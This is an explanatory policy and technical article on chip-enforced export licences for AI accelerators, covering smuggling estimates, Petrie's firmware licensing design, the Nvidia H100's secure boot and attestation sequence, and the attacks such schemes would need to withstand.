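# Mandatory secure boot on exported AI chips: debug modes, firmware choices and whether the boot checks can be bypassed

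## How a licence enforced by the chip would work, and why it depends on the boot sequence

Mandatory secure boot is a start-up process that lets a computer chip run only the low-level software its designer has approved, and that the chip's owner cannot turn off. Phones and game consoles have used versions of it for years. It matters to export policy because several researchers have proposed that advanced AI chips should stop working unless they hold a current licence from a regulator. In the version of that proposal that would be quickest to implement, the licence check is part of the low-level software, so an owner who can start the chip with different software can avoid the check.

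The chips at issue are the processors that train and run large AI models in data centres. The US company Nvidia designs most of them. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted their export to China and some other countries, and it has changed the rules several times. In January 2026 new licensing reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), counts this among the mixed signals about what the controls are for. However strict the rules are, they apply mainly at the point of sale and do little to stop a buyer in a third country from later shipping a chip onward.

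Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The H100 is a data-centre chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. One starts from court cases and press reports about chips leaving lawful channels and scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. The other uses reports about sellers in China's grey market and multiplies the number of sellers by the amount each probably sells. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, for which the model uses a range of 10% to 80%. The median estimate for the number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because many of the smuggled chips are newer and more powerful than an H100.

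An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI modelled the grey-market half of its figure on the CNAS method. Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page lists this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

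The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces the controls, relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and overseas inspections. Inspections can miss smuggled chips. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that one scheme used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had gone to China. Congress has considered requiring chips to prove their location. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with one of the researchers who studied the idea at Georgetown University's CSET, reports that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. The checks would not stop a chip from working in the wrong country, which is the gap a licence inside the chip would fill.

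### What happens when a chip starts

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, such as clock speeds, memory and power. It runs before any operating system or AI program, and all the software that runs on top of it depends on it. The vendor is the company that designs the chip and approves its firmware. "Owner" here means whoever physically holds the chip, including someone who got it unlawfully.

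A chip starts in stages. The first instructions come from the boot ROM, a small block of code that the manufacturer fixes into the silicon and that no update can change. The boot ROM loads a larger piece of firmware from a memory chip on the circuit board, which may load a third piece, and so on until the processor is ready for work. Someone with the right equipment can write to the memory chip, so the boot ROM needs a way to tell approved firmware from anything else.

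A digital signature shows that the vendor approved a particular firmware file or licence. The vendor holds two mathematically related numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. It uses the private key and a firmware file to compute a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, and the check fails if even one bit of the file has changed. The public key is of no practical help in producing a new signature. A private key used to sign firmware or licences is called a signing key.

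Secure boot applies the signature test at each stage. The boot ROM checks the second piece of firmware before handing control to it, the second piece checks the third, and the process stops if any check fails. Nothing checks the boot ROM, because nothing runs before it. Engineers call such a component the root of trust because all the later checks rely on it being correct. An error in it stays for the life of the chip.

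The boot ROM is identical on every chip of a model, so anything that has to differ between chips, or change once after manufacture, goes elsewhere, often into a bank of fuses. A fuse is a one-time-programmable bit, which an electrical pulse permanently switches from one state to the other. Fuses can hold a chip's unique identity, a fingerprint of the vendor's public key, and the counter behind rollback protection, which only rises and makes the chip refuse firmware older than a set version. They usually also hold the lifecycle state, which records whether the chip is in testing, production, repair or retirement.

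### From licence to halt

Two American reports from January 2024 proposed chips that need a licence to run. They were a RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, and CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*. Kulp and colleagues used the name "offline licensing" for a scheme in which a chip works only while it holds a signed, unexpired usage allowance, with no network connection needed. A smuggler will keep a stolen chip off the internet, so a regulator cannot count on sending it a signal to stop, but the allowance expires without one.

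*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of such mechanisms, summarises the RAND version, in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. The owner could presumably still switch the chip on, test it and load a new licence. Kulp and colleagues compared the scheme with Intel On Demand, a commercial product in which customers unlock features already present in an Intel processor. They also observed that the H100 already counts its own operations, memory accesses and power use, so part of the metering exists. The commercial motive, stated in their subtitle, was to exempt chips with such mechanisms from export controls that would otherwise cover them. Similar exchanges are still being proposed. For example, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* includes offline licensing among the features that could qualify a chip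 for easier export terms.

Neither 2024 report worked out the scheme in the detail an engineer would need. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, tried to do so for the simplest possible version, which a vendor could deliver as a firmware update to chips already on the market. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. His design depends on existing chips already having the features it needs, such as secure boot. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also raises the possibility that some of these mechanisms need no new silicon for this reason.

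In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file containing the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity of the one chip it is for, and a licence number. A clock cycle is one tick of the timer that paces a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with its own private key, which is separate from the vendor's. Petrie chose cycles over finer measures because every AI chip can count them, they track running time closely, and the aim is only to switch chips on or off. A chip also tends to have several clocks, and comparing them can reveal tampering.

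The licensing code takes over once secure boot has finished. It searches the chip's permanent memory for a licence and runs four checks on any it finds.

1. The chip identity in the licence must match this chip, so that one licence cannot serve a whole warehouse.
2. The licence number must be higher than the highest number the chip has used before, so that an old licence cannot come round again.
3. The allowance must be a sensible quantity. Petrie's example of a bad one is a negative number.
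4. The signature must fit the file and the regulator's public key.

If no licence passes, the chip reports that it has none, requests more and does not compute. If one passes, the chip first records the licence number as used, in memory the owner should not be able to rewrite. It then adds the licence's cycles to a meter and works normally. The meter counts down as the clock ticks, and at zero the chip halts and checks for another licence. An owner in good standing could load several licences in advance and never notice the changeover.

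Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, would use them up in about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. Five years of continuous running would take about 268 licences.

That total runs into a physical limit. The chip has to record which licences it has used in a form the owner cannot reverse. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could copy its contents before loading a licence, run the chip until the allowance is gone, and then restore the copy. Signing the record does not help, because the old copy also has a valid signature. Fuses solve the problem because nobody can unset them. Petrie suggests using spare ones, but he expects a chip to have only tens or hundreds, and the simplest way to count licences is to use one fuse for each.

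With 100 spare fuses and a five-year life, each licence has to last about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10^15 cycles at 1.7 GHz. With 30 fuses, it has to last two months. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, estimates that daily licences over five years would need about 2,000 bits. A chip can keep working until its licence runs out, even after a regulator has decided to cut it off, so having fewer fuses makes enforcement slower. These figures also assume that the chip never loses power partway through a licence. In the 2024 design, a chip that loses power loses whatever was left on its current licence, so every restart takes a new licence and a new fuse. A chip with 100 fuses could therefore start only 100 times, however little work it did between restarts. If it restarted once a week, it would run out of fuses in under two years.

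Petrie's alternative does not need the record. Each time the chip starts, it produces a request containing a new random number. The owner sends the request to the regulator by any convenient route, the regulator signs it, and the owner loads the signed reply into the chip. The chip then runs for a set number of operations before it needs another reply. An old reply won't work because it matches only the random number in its own request. Petrie calculates that with a 128-bit random number, the chance that a new request matches any earlier one is around 10^-25, even after 36 trillion licences. The drawbacks are inconvenience and some added complexity. Owners can no longer store replies for later restarts, and a data centre recovering from a power cut would need a reply for every chip before it could resume work.

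### One layer holds nearly every check

Petrie described the ways an owner might cheat this scheme and possible defences against each. The right-hand column of the table below adds where each defence is located.

| Attack | What the owner gains | Proposed defence | Where the defence sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load altered firmware, or an older approved version from before licensing | Use with no licence at all | Secure boot and rollback protection | In the boot sequence, before the licensing code runs |
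| Use one licence repeatedly | Unlimited use of one chip | A permanent record of used licences, or a fresh request at each start | Licensing firmware, with fuses or a random number generator |
| Use one licence on many chips | Many chips for the price of one | A chip identity that is hard to alter | Licensing firmware, with fuses |
| Tamper with the meter | Uncounted use | Several meters; a mismatch cancels the remaining allowance | Licensing firmware and circuits |
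| Run work in a way that avoids the usage checks | Use beyond the allowance | Tie the checks to operations that happen often and are hard to disable | Licensing firmware |
| Disable the halt | Use beyond the allowance | Depends on how the vendor builds it | Licensing firmware, perhaps circuits |
| Steal the regulator's private key | Forged licences | Several regulators sign each licence | Outside the chip |
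| Steal the vendor's signing key, or recruit an insider | Altered firmware that passes secure boot | Guard the key | Outside the chip |
| Stockpile licences | Use after the regulator stops issuing them | Proof of use before any new licence | The regulator's office, relying on a report from the chip |

The attack in the first row makes most of the others unnecessary. The firmware contains the four checks and the instructions that lower the meter and halt the chip. It also contains the regulator's public key, against which the chip tests every licence, and only the vendor's signature on the firmware file protects that key. An owner who can run firmware of their own choosing can delete the instruction to halt, or replace the regulator's key with their own and issue themselves valid licences. They do not need to forge a licence, reset a fuse or slow a meter. Petrie writes that with alternative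 firmware, attackers "could circumvent the entire mechanism".

Even a licence with flawless cryptography protects nothing if the chip can run firmware that doesn't enforce it. The boot sequence therefore has to block such firmware every time, and an owner could try to get around it in several ways. The vendor may have signed an older firmware version that lacks the licence check or contains a bug, and the owner could try to load that. The chip may have a debug mode, which gives engineers access to internals that normal users can't reach, and that mode may allow unapproved code to run. The owner could also use fault injection, which means disturbing the chip's power, clock or circuits so that it skips or miscalculates a check.

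Attestation might serve as a second line of defence when the owner still needs something from the regulator. The chip sends out a report of its identity, firmware and settings, signed with a private key unique to that chip. The vendor keeps a list of the matching public keys, so a distant regulator can tell that the report came from a genuine chip. Petrie wants attestation to confirm that an owner who installs the licensing firmware has also blocked the older versions, and to show that licences are being used up and not hoarded.

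But an attestation report cannot disable the chip that sends it. Companies that rely on attestation today usually control something the chip needs. CNAS gives the example of Google, which remotely verifies that chips in its own data centres are uncompromised, and a company in that position can take a suspect machine out of service. With a diverted chip, a regulator can only withhold the next licence, and a chip running altered firmware can work without one. The chip's owner can also ignore the regulator's request for a report. The lack of a reply is informative and may lead to an investigation, but the chip can keep training models in the meantime.

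### Protecting the owner, and holding against the owner

Secure boot is usually meant to protect a machine's owner from intruders, not to enforce export controls. *Using Hardware-Enabled Security to Ensure 5G System Platform Integrity*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes LoJax, malicious software discovered in 2018 that can hide in a server's firmware. There it survives reinstallation of the operating system, stays invisible to virus scans running above the firmware, and has full access to everything on the machine. Owners have good reason to want secure boot because it is meant to keep such code from running.

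Ordinary secure boot protects the owner from intruders, so the owner can be left in control of it. Many personal computers have a menu in which the user can turn secure boot off or install other keys, and the protection is still worth having because the typical intruder attacks over the internet, not from the keyboard. A licence enforced by the chip needs mandatory secure boot, which the owner cannot turn off or re-key. The signatures and the sequence of stages can be exactly the same, but the person trying to get past them is now the owner.

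An owner trying to bypass secure boot physically has the chip. They can spend months on it, open the casing, attach instruments, and buy extra chips to practise on and ruin. They also have good reason to refuse security updates, which an owner protected by secure boot would gladly install. In a critique of the two 2024 reports, Rohlf (2024) similarly argues that patching will be harder than for ordinary systems because the adversary has the device. CNAS concedes that vendors do not typically design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Even an excellent record of keeping hackers out of data centres is therefore rather weak evidence of how well a chip would resist the data centre's own engineers.

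### What "unbypassable" has to mean

Discussions of mandatory secure boot often turn on whether the owner can bypass it, and people use the word in at least three senses.

The weakest claim is that there is no sanctioned bypass, meaning the vendor has provided no menu, key or service mode that lets an owner skip the check. This describes what the vendor intended, so it can be true even of a chip whose boot ROM contains a disastrous mistake.

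A stronger claim is that no scalable bypass exists, meaning no method that, once discovered, cheaply unlocks thousands of chips. A laboratory with expensive equipment and some luck might still defeat the check on an individual chip.

The strongest claim is that nobody can bypass the boot checks, however much they spend. No serious proposal includes this claim for a chip in an opponent's possession.

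A licensing scheme needs boot checks that can't be bypassed at scale. Large AI models need large numbers of chips, so a handful of unlocked chips changes little. Petrie gives priority to attacks that an owner could apply at low cost to thousands of chips, and his 2025 paper sets the goal of preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 or more. The scheme must also rule out vendor-approved bypasses, since a vendor's own service mode could be the most scalable bypass if it leaked.

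How well an attack scales matters more than how difficult it is to develop, as some rough arithmetic shows. In the largest case in Epoch AI's list, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment containing about 80,000 chips. That is around $31,000 per chip, before any black-market premium. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. If the project spent all of it on finding one flaw common to every chip, and used that flaw on the roughly 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in two years, the cost would be about $2,100 per chip, a modest addition to a $31,000 purchase. An attack that needs $50,000 of skilled labour per chip, and destroys some of the chips, would be a bad bargain even though it would cost far less than a billion dollars to start.

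Rohlf draws a stricter conclusion, arguing that an implementation must be "near perfect" to have long-term value because an adversary facing an export control will invest far more than the people who break into iPhones. But the condition he sets is also about scale, since he wants the cost of an attack to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. He contrasts a programming error that lets an attacker run arbitrary code on every chip at once with a design that forces the attacker to extract a different secret from each chip by hand.

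Both positions can be right, but about different kinds of flaw. Every chip of a model carries the same boot ROM and most will run the same firmware, so a single bug could affect most or all of them, and the code has to be close to perfect. Protection against physical attacks can be less strict if the ten-thousandth chip costs about as much to break as the first. That won't be true if breaking open one chip reveals a secret that all the chips share, or exposes code in which the attacker then finds a bug, because the attacker could then break the rest cheaply.

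Ansari proposes a related standard, tamper-evident assurance, which draws on arms control and is modelled on nuclear inspections. He argues that the hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and other non-state groups, and should leave traces that inspectors can find when a state attacks its own chips. This suits a treaty between states that admit inspectors, but it works less well for smuggled chips because nobody can inspect a chip whose location is unknown.

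### A separate security module

CNAS proposed putting the licence check in a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would be more robust than putting it in the main firmware. The module would confirm that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date and, where the rules require one, that the chip has its own current operating licence. If any of these checks failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

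The order of events differs from Petrie's design, so the module can refuse to let the chip run on outdated firmware. Once the vendor has fixed a flaw, owners have to install the fix or lose the use of the chip. Replacing the main firmware would also no longer remove the licence check, because the check is in the module. But the module is itself a small computer with its own code and start-up sequence, and someone who could load altered code into it could remove the check, as an owner with altered firmware could in Petrie's design. Still, there is less to get right in the module, and engineers can design it from the beginning with a hostile owner in mind.

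How well the module must resist tampering depends on who owns the chip. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Owners in the first have little will to cheat, those in the second would cheat only in secret, and those in the third would take the chips apart without caring who knew. CNAS's timetable strengthens the defences in stages. Early on, firmware updates could add a simple operating licence, as an extra precaution, to chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. Next would come chips on which tampering leaves permanent marks, which is enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would work towards resisting tampering outright, so that inspections matter less. This last stage is needed when the owner is openly hostile or inspectors can't find them.

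CNAS judged that leading firms could reach adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work, and regarded the remaining work as a moderate extension of existing features. Ansari, citing the same CNAS work, adds four years for the new chips to become widespread enough to matter. Had the work begun in January 2024, when the report came out, broad coverage would arrive roughly between mid-2029 and early 2032. Ansari rates licensing that builds on existing commercial security features as near-term engineering, but says a version able to withstand a hostile state still requires research and development. The ratings differ because the second version needs secure boot that holds against the chip's owner, which is more than vendors sell today.

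The firmware route exists because of that wait. Petrie thought it could be in place within a year and that a later hardware version could accept the same licences, so regulators could set up the paperwork early. But he acknowledged in the abstract of his 2024 paper that the system is open to physical attack without hardware changes, and in 2025 he described such firmware schemes as potentially vulnerable at single points of failure.

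For chips already sold, Petrie suggests requiring the firmware update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment on future purchases. That would put pressure on a company that buys openly from Nvidia, but not on the holders of several hundred thousand smuggled chips, which will go on running firmware that doesn't check for a licence. Rohlf adds that the scheme also fails if any comparable chip ships without the mechanism, since buyers who want to avoid it will choose that one. A licence in the chip is therefore a measure for future exports, and its worth depends on how well the boot sequence of those chips is built. According to CNAS, current AI chips have some but not all of the parts its design calls for.

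## How an Nvidia H100 starts and checks its firmware

The H100 is the best-documented AI chip, largely because it supports confidential computing, a feature unrelated to exports. Confidential computing lets customers rent a chip in someone else's data centre and keep their data secret from the company that runs the machine. Customers won't trust this arrangement unless they can check what firmware the chip is running, so Nvidia has had to explain part of its start-up process. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for such systems, says the firmware check is meant to ensure that the device's owner has not tampered with it, and an export licence also has to hold up against tampering by the owner.

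Nvidia still does not publish most of the detail. In the developer forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, a user asked about two of the security components, and an Nvidia representative answered that the company does not document them further. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together much of what outsiders know. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, presented the work at the MLSys conference in 2026. For testing, they assigned one of a server's eight H100s to a protected virtual machine.

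The researchers could not read the firmware inside the chip. Instead, they added logging to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, the program on the host computer that operates the chip, and made the closed parts use modified libraries. They then compared the recorded traffic with Nvidia's patents. They therefore directly observed what passes between host and chip, but inferred much of what they report about the chip's interior.

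### The four components

If the board has an external controller, called the CEC, it starts first. Three small processors inside the H100 follow: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and a security processor called SEC2. An Nvidia engineer gave this order in another forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller...*.

The CEC is a separate chip on the circuit board, made by Microchip. It controls the flash memory that holds the card's start-up firmware, and it checks that firmware before letting the H100 start from it. In its product brief for the H100 NVL card, Nvidia (2024) states that the CEC provides code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. With key revocation, firmware signed with a withdrawn key no longer passes the check. Nvidia does not identify the key that the CEC checks against.

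The FSP starts from its own boot ROM, which checks the FSP's firmware. If the board has a CEC, this is the second check of the same file, and the file must pass both. Otherwise, the FSP's boot ROM is the root of trust and makes the only check at this stage. The key used here is also undocumented, though *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the firmware must carry Nvidia's signature. (Hopper is the H100's generation and Blackwell the one after it.) According to the Linux kernel documentation's page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the chip has power and has finished its own secure boot by the time the host's driver loads.

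The GSP manages the rest of the chip. Its firmware comes in two pieces, a small first program and a much larger resource manager, and both usually arrive as files bundled with Nvidia's driver. The host supplies them afresh at start-up:

1. The driver copies the files into ordinary host memory. It sends the FSP a message with the location of the small program, a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), a signature and a public key.
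2. The FSP copies in the small program and checks its signature. If the signature passes, the program runs.
3. The small program reserves memory on the card, copies the resource manager into it and checks that as well.
4. The GSP starts running the resource manager.

In the first step, the public key travels in the same message as the signature, so the signature check stops altered firmware only if the FSP also tests whether the key is Nvidia's. Otherwise, an owner could sign altered firmware with their own private key and send the matching public key. The FSP almost certainly does test the key, probably against a fingerprint in the fuses, but the kernel page covers only the message and the signature check. Nvidia does document such a safeguard for BlueField, a line of network processors whose boot ROM compares the supplied key with a hash in the fuses.

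SEC2 starts last. In confidential-computing mode, it decrypts and verifies material arriving from the host and wipes memory between customers. According to the engineer, the GSP starts SEC2, but this happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it, so it is not publicly known what the GSP checks or which key it uses. SEC2's role has also changed between generations. In Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the boot checks began in SEC2. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, but the Linux kernel documentation describes the same FSP-led sequence for Blackwell as for the H100.

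If the FSP does not continue the boot, the chip does not start. The forum thread *VBIOS update on H100 (Intel TDX + H100)* describes an H100 that failed this way because the FSP had rejected the driver's boot commands. The likely cause was out-of-date firmware on the card, and the only fix offered was to update it. So one small processor can already keep the whole H100 from working, which is roughly what a licence needs.

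### Where a licence check could sit

The resource manager is the obvious place to put Petrie's licensing code. It controls the chip throughout operation, so the code could check the meter and halt the chip. Nvidia could also deliver the code to existing customers in an ordinary driver release.

The host chooses which resource manager to supply. An owner who keeps an old driver also keeps an old resource manager, which has a valid Nvidia signature but no licence check. The FSP would have to enforce a minimum version for the files the driver supplies to block it. Nvidia documents rollback protection for the firmware stored on the card. The kernel page lists no minimum version in the driver's message, though the signed file could contain a version number that the FSP reads.

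A licence check in the FSP's own firmware would be harder to avoid. That firmware is stored on the card, so if it accepted GSP files only with a valid licence, it would block old drivers as well as new ones. A check at start-up does not meter later use, so the GSP would still have to do that. The FSP could accept only a resource manager that meters use.

The CEC could in principle also run the check, since it can already prevent start-up. But it is a poor choice against a hostile owner, who can reach its connections on the circuit board without opening the H100's package.

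The FSP lets the host read and change settings such as error correction and confidential-computing mode, which the card saves for the next start in a memory called the InfoROM. This storage is unsuitable for recording used licences because Nvidia designed the settings to be changed, and a record of used licences must never revert to an earlier state.

### How the chip proves what it is running

H100 attestation begins in the factory, where Nvidia burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into the chip's fuses. At start-up, the chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware (hashes of individual pieces of firmware or settings) to derive a second private key, the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the attestation reports.

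Sources disagree about which component does the signing. The Nvidia engineer said it was a partition of the GSP, the patents point to SEC2, and an Nvidia conference talk named the FSP. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't matter for security because Nvidia's design trusts all three components.

The verifier is normally a program in the customer's protected virtual machine. It assembles a chain of five certificates, in which each one authenticates the next. The chip supplies the attestation and device certificates, and the driver supplies those for the provisioning authority, the chip model and Nvidia's root. Because a compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, the verifier uses its own trusted copy instead. It then checks the signatures and queries an Nvidia online service for revoked certificates.

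The verifier only then requests the report, which contains 64 measurements. The right values depend on the firmware and driver versions, so the verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of reference values and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a chip in confidential mode runs customers' programs only after attestation succeeds. The customer chooses whether to take the last step, which switches the chip to its ready state. This resembles a licence check, but it protects customers from the company that owns the machine, and customers operate it themselves. A smuggler is both owner and customer, and can leave confidential mode off.

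A measurement mismatch does not always mean tampering. In an advisory about memory repairs, Nvidia explains that its diagnostics can permanently disable a faulty memory channel on some Hopper chips by programming fuses. The repaired chip works normally, but its measurements change, so older drivers report an attestation failure. A regulator that refused licences after every mismatch would have refused them to honest owners of repaired chips.

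The security firm CENSUS tested confidential virtual machines with H100s on Google's cloud and found that the main attestation steps worked as expected, but that outsiders cannot independently verify the firmware that attestation depends on. A valid report shows that the chip is running firmware Nvidia approved, but a regulator would have to trust Nvidia that this firmware is good.

### What the host can reach

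A running chip has many registers, small storage locations through which the host reads the chip's status and changes its settings. Most are undocumented. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that simulates an attacker who controls the host, and ran it in both modes. The program reads the H100's entire 16-megabyte window of register addresses four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads.

In normal mode, 7.94% of the fields (roughly 333,000) returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error. In confidential mode, where a hardware filter hid nearly all the fields, 0.02% (1,042) returned a nonzero value and 99.78% returned zero. A zero could mean either that the filter was hiding the field or that there was nothing at that address. Gu and colleagues could not tell what the 1,042 fields do or why the host needs them, and they asked Nvidia to explain.

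For export licensing, the normal-mode figure matters more, because a smuggler would choose that mode unless the firmware ruled it out. The figure counts the fields the host can read and doesn't show whether writing to them would be dangerous. Most are probably harmless, but someone with access to Nvidia's internal documents would have to confirm that none of them lets the owner slow the licence meter or cancel the halt.

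Confidential mode leaves some gaps. The driver and the GSP exchange encrypted commands through shared host memory, but the markers showing which command comes next are unencrypted. An attacker on the host could use these markers to reorder, repeat or drop commands without reading them. A licensing design that sent its halt order or meter readings this way would have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia. None of these findings provides a way to bypass the signature checks at start-up.

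### Testing Petrie's inference

Petrie concluded that the H100 appears to have every hardware feature his scheme strictly needs. His evidence was one sentence in the H100 NVL product brief that lists authentication, rollback protection and key revocation as functions of the CEC. He reasoned that rollback protection has to store the lowest permitted firmware version somewhere the owner cannot alter, so the H100 must have secure permanent memory. He said he did not know how much of that memory was free.

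| Feature | What Nvidia documents | What researchers infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification | The chip runs only firmware with Nvidia's signature | The detailed sequence, from driver code and observed traffic | Whether every H100 board enforces it |
| Rollback protection | The CEC applies it to firmware on the card | The H100 itself also has it | Whether it covers the files the driver supplies |
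| Permanent memory for used licences | Repair diagnostics can program some fuses after sale | Tens or hundreds of spare bits, by Petrie's guess | How many are free, and whether licensing code could write to them |
| Unique identity | A key fused into each chip | Only SEC2 can read the key, according to the patents | How well the key would survive a physical attack |
| Attestation | A signed report on firmware and settings | The report's 64 records and five certificates | Whether any record shows the rollback counter |

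Petrie's logic is sound, but the memory he deduced may be in the CEC, since that is the part the sentence describes. Licensing code on the H100 would then need a protected way to write to a separate part. Better support comes from the older Ampere-generation A16 card, which Nvidia sold both with and without a CEC. According to its brief (Nvidia, 2023), secure boot and rollback protection are in the GPU chip itself, while key revocation and attestation need the CEC. It would be strange if Nvidia had removed on-chip rollback protection from the H100, a later and more security-conscious design, but the H100 briefs do not confirm that it is there.

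It is less clear whether every H100 enforces secure boot. In the first brief for the H100 PCIe card, Nvidia (2022) listed secure boot through the CEC as "Supported", which leaves open whether it is always on. Nertney and Mandakolathur write in their white paper that the GPU will "always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware", but they do not address each board separately. The Nvidia engineer's phrase "if present" suggests that some H100 boards have no CEC. For the BlueField line, Nvidia gives buyers a command to check whether their unit supports secure boot, which implies that some units do not.

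There is good evidence that the H100 verifies its firmware, but the idea that it could keep a tamper-proof record of used licences is mostly guesswork. The memory-repair advisory gives that idea slight support, since it shows that Nvidia's tools can program fuses on chips customers already have. If the chip has too little room for the record, Petrie's alternative of a fresh request at every start would avoid the need for one.

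### Attacks the design leaves out

Nvidia's threat model, the attacks a product is meant to withstand, covers software attacks, attempts to load old software and "basic" physical attacks, such as using a device to eavesdrop on the connection between chip and host. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which Gu and colleagues say include opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring. They note that the dense packaging makes this difficult and likely to ruin the silicon.

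That limit makes sense for a cloud service, where an operator who destroyed an expensive chip to read one customer's data would lose more than they gained, but a smuggler with thousands of chips can sacrifice a few. Nvidia has still added some protection against physical attacks. In a developer blog post, it lists countermeasures against fault injection among the features added in the Turing and Ampere generations, but doesn't say how strong they are.

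Nvidia also excludes denial-of-service attacks, which stop the chip from working. A data centre's owner can always cut the power, and confidential computing is only meant to keep the customer's data secret when that happens. Under an export licence, the regulator wants to stop the chip and the owner wants to keep it running, so even a design that protects data perfectly may do nothing to help the regulator stop it.

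The H100 has passed one outside assessment. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces that the chip was validated under FIPS 140-3, a standard that the US and Canadian governments use for cryptographic equipment. The dates of neighbouring certificates in atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* list suggest that this happened in late July or early August 2026. The H100 passed at Level 2 of four, which requires that physical tampering leave evidence. Levels 3 and 4 require stronger physical protection.

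### Blackwell, later chips and rivals

Most of what Nvidia has published about Blackwell concerns customers' data, and the documented start-up sequence has changed little from the H100's. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its main memory and its links to other GPUs unencrypted, and that Blackwell's B100 encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a customer checking a report from the Intel processor together with one from the GPU, and says that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain has passed.

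Attestation does not yet cover every part of a Blackwell server. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines the B300, which lets several customers share the switches connecting a server's GPUs. A customer can verify that a GPU is in confidential mode and that the connections appear healthy, but the signed evidence does not cover the program that manages the switches or the routes it has set. A regulator could not use this evidence to prove how many chips were working together.

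Nvidia's glossary for its Blackwell rack systems lists both external and internal roots of trust, so the company has evidently kept the two-part arrangement in some form. Red Hat expects confidential computing to extend to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs shows that a security controller for Vera, another of Nvidia's newer chips, entered the FIPS 140-3 process in August 2026. Approval would give outsiders some independent evidence about that controller, but not about the whole boot sequence.

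Much less is public about Nvidia's competitors. When *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared in September 2025, Nvidia was the only company offering confidential computing on AI accelerators at large scale, so its rivals had less reason to explain their boot checks to customers. In the study by Gu and colleagues, AMD's confidential-computing technology protects the server's main processor, which doesn't show how AMD's AI accelerators start. There also appears to be no detailed public account of how Google's AI chips verify their firmware. For an export rule that covered AMD or Google chips, regulators would first have to get from those companies the kind of information that Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct for the H100.

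## Firmware choices: signing keys, old versions and updates

A chip that runs only signed firmware will run anything the vendor has signed, including old releases, test builds and releases with serious bugs. A licence check in firmware therefore depends on decisions that have little to do with cryptography: who has to sign, which chips accept each file, how long old versions stay usable, and how a chip with damaged firmware gets a new copy.

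Nvidia leaves most of these choices undocumented for the H100, but Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that companies can build into their own data-centre chips, documents them. CHIPS Alliance (2024) publishes the specification, with contributions from AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server products. It was not designed for export control, so some of its choices suit a licence scheme and others would need changing.

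### Who signs

In the simplest and usual arrangement, only the vendor signs firmware. The vendor can then release an urgent fix without anyone else's approval. But anyone who obtains the signing key can sign firmware that has no licence check, and every chip that trusts the key will accept it. Petrie also considers an employee who plants a backdoor or gets a modified version signed, neither of which requires stealing the key.

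Nvidia has already lost signing keys of another kind. The company said in a statement that it learned of an intrusion on 23 February 2022, and that the attacker had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and had begun leaking it (IT Pro, *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*, 2022). SecurityWeek reported that a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have over a terabyte of data. Sophos quotes a message in which the alleged hackers demanded a firmware update to remove the cryptocurrency mining limits on Nvidia's graphics cards.

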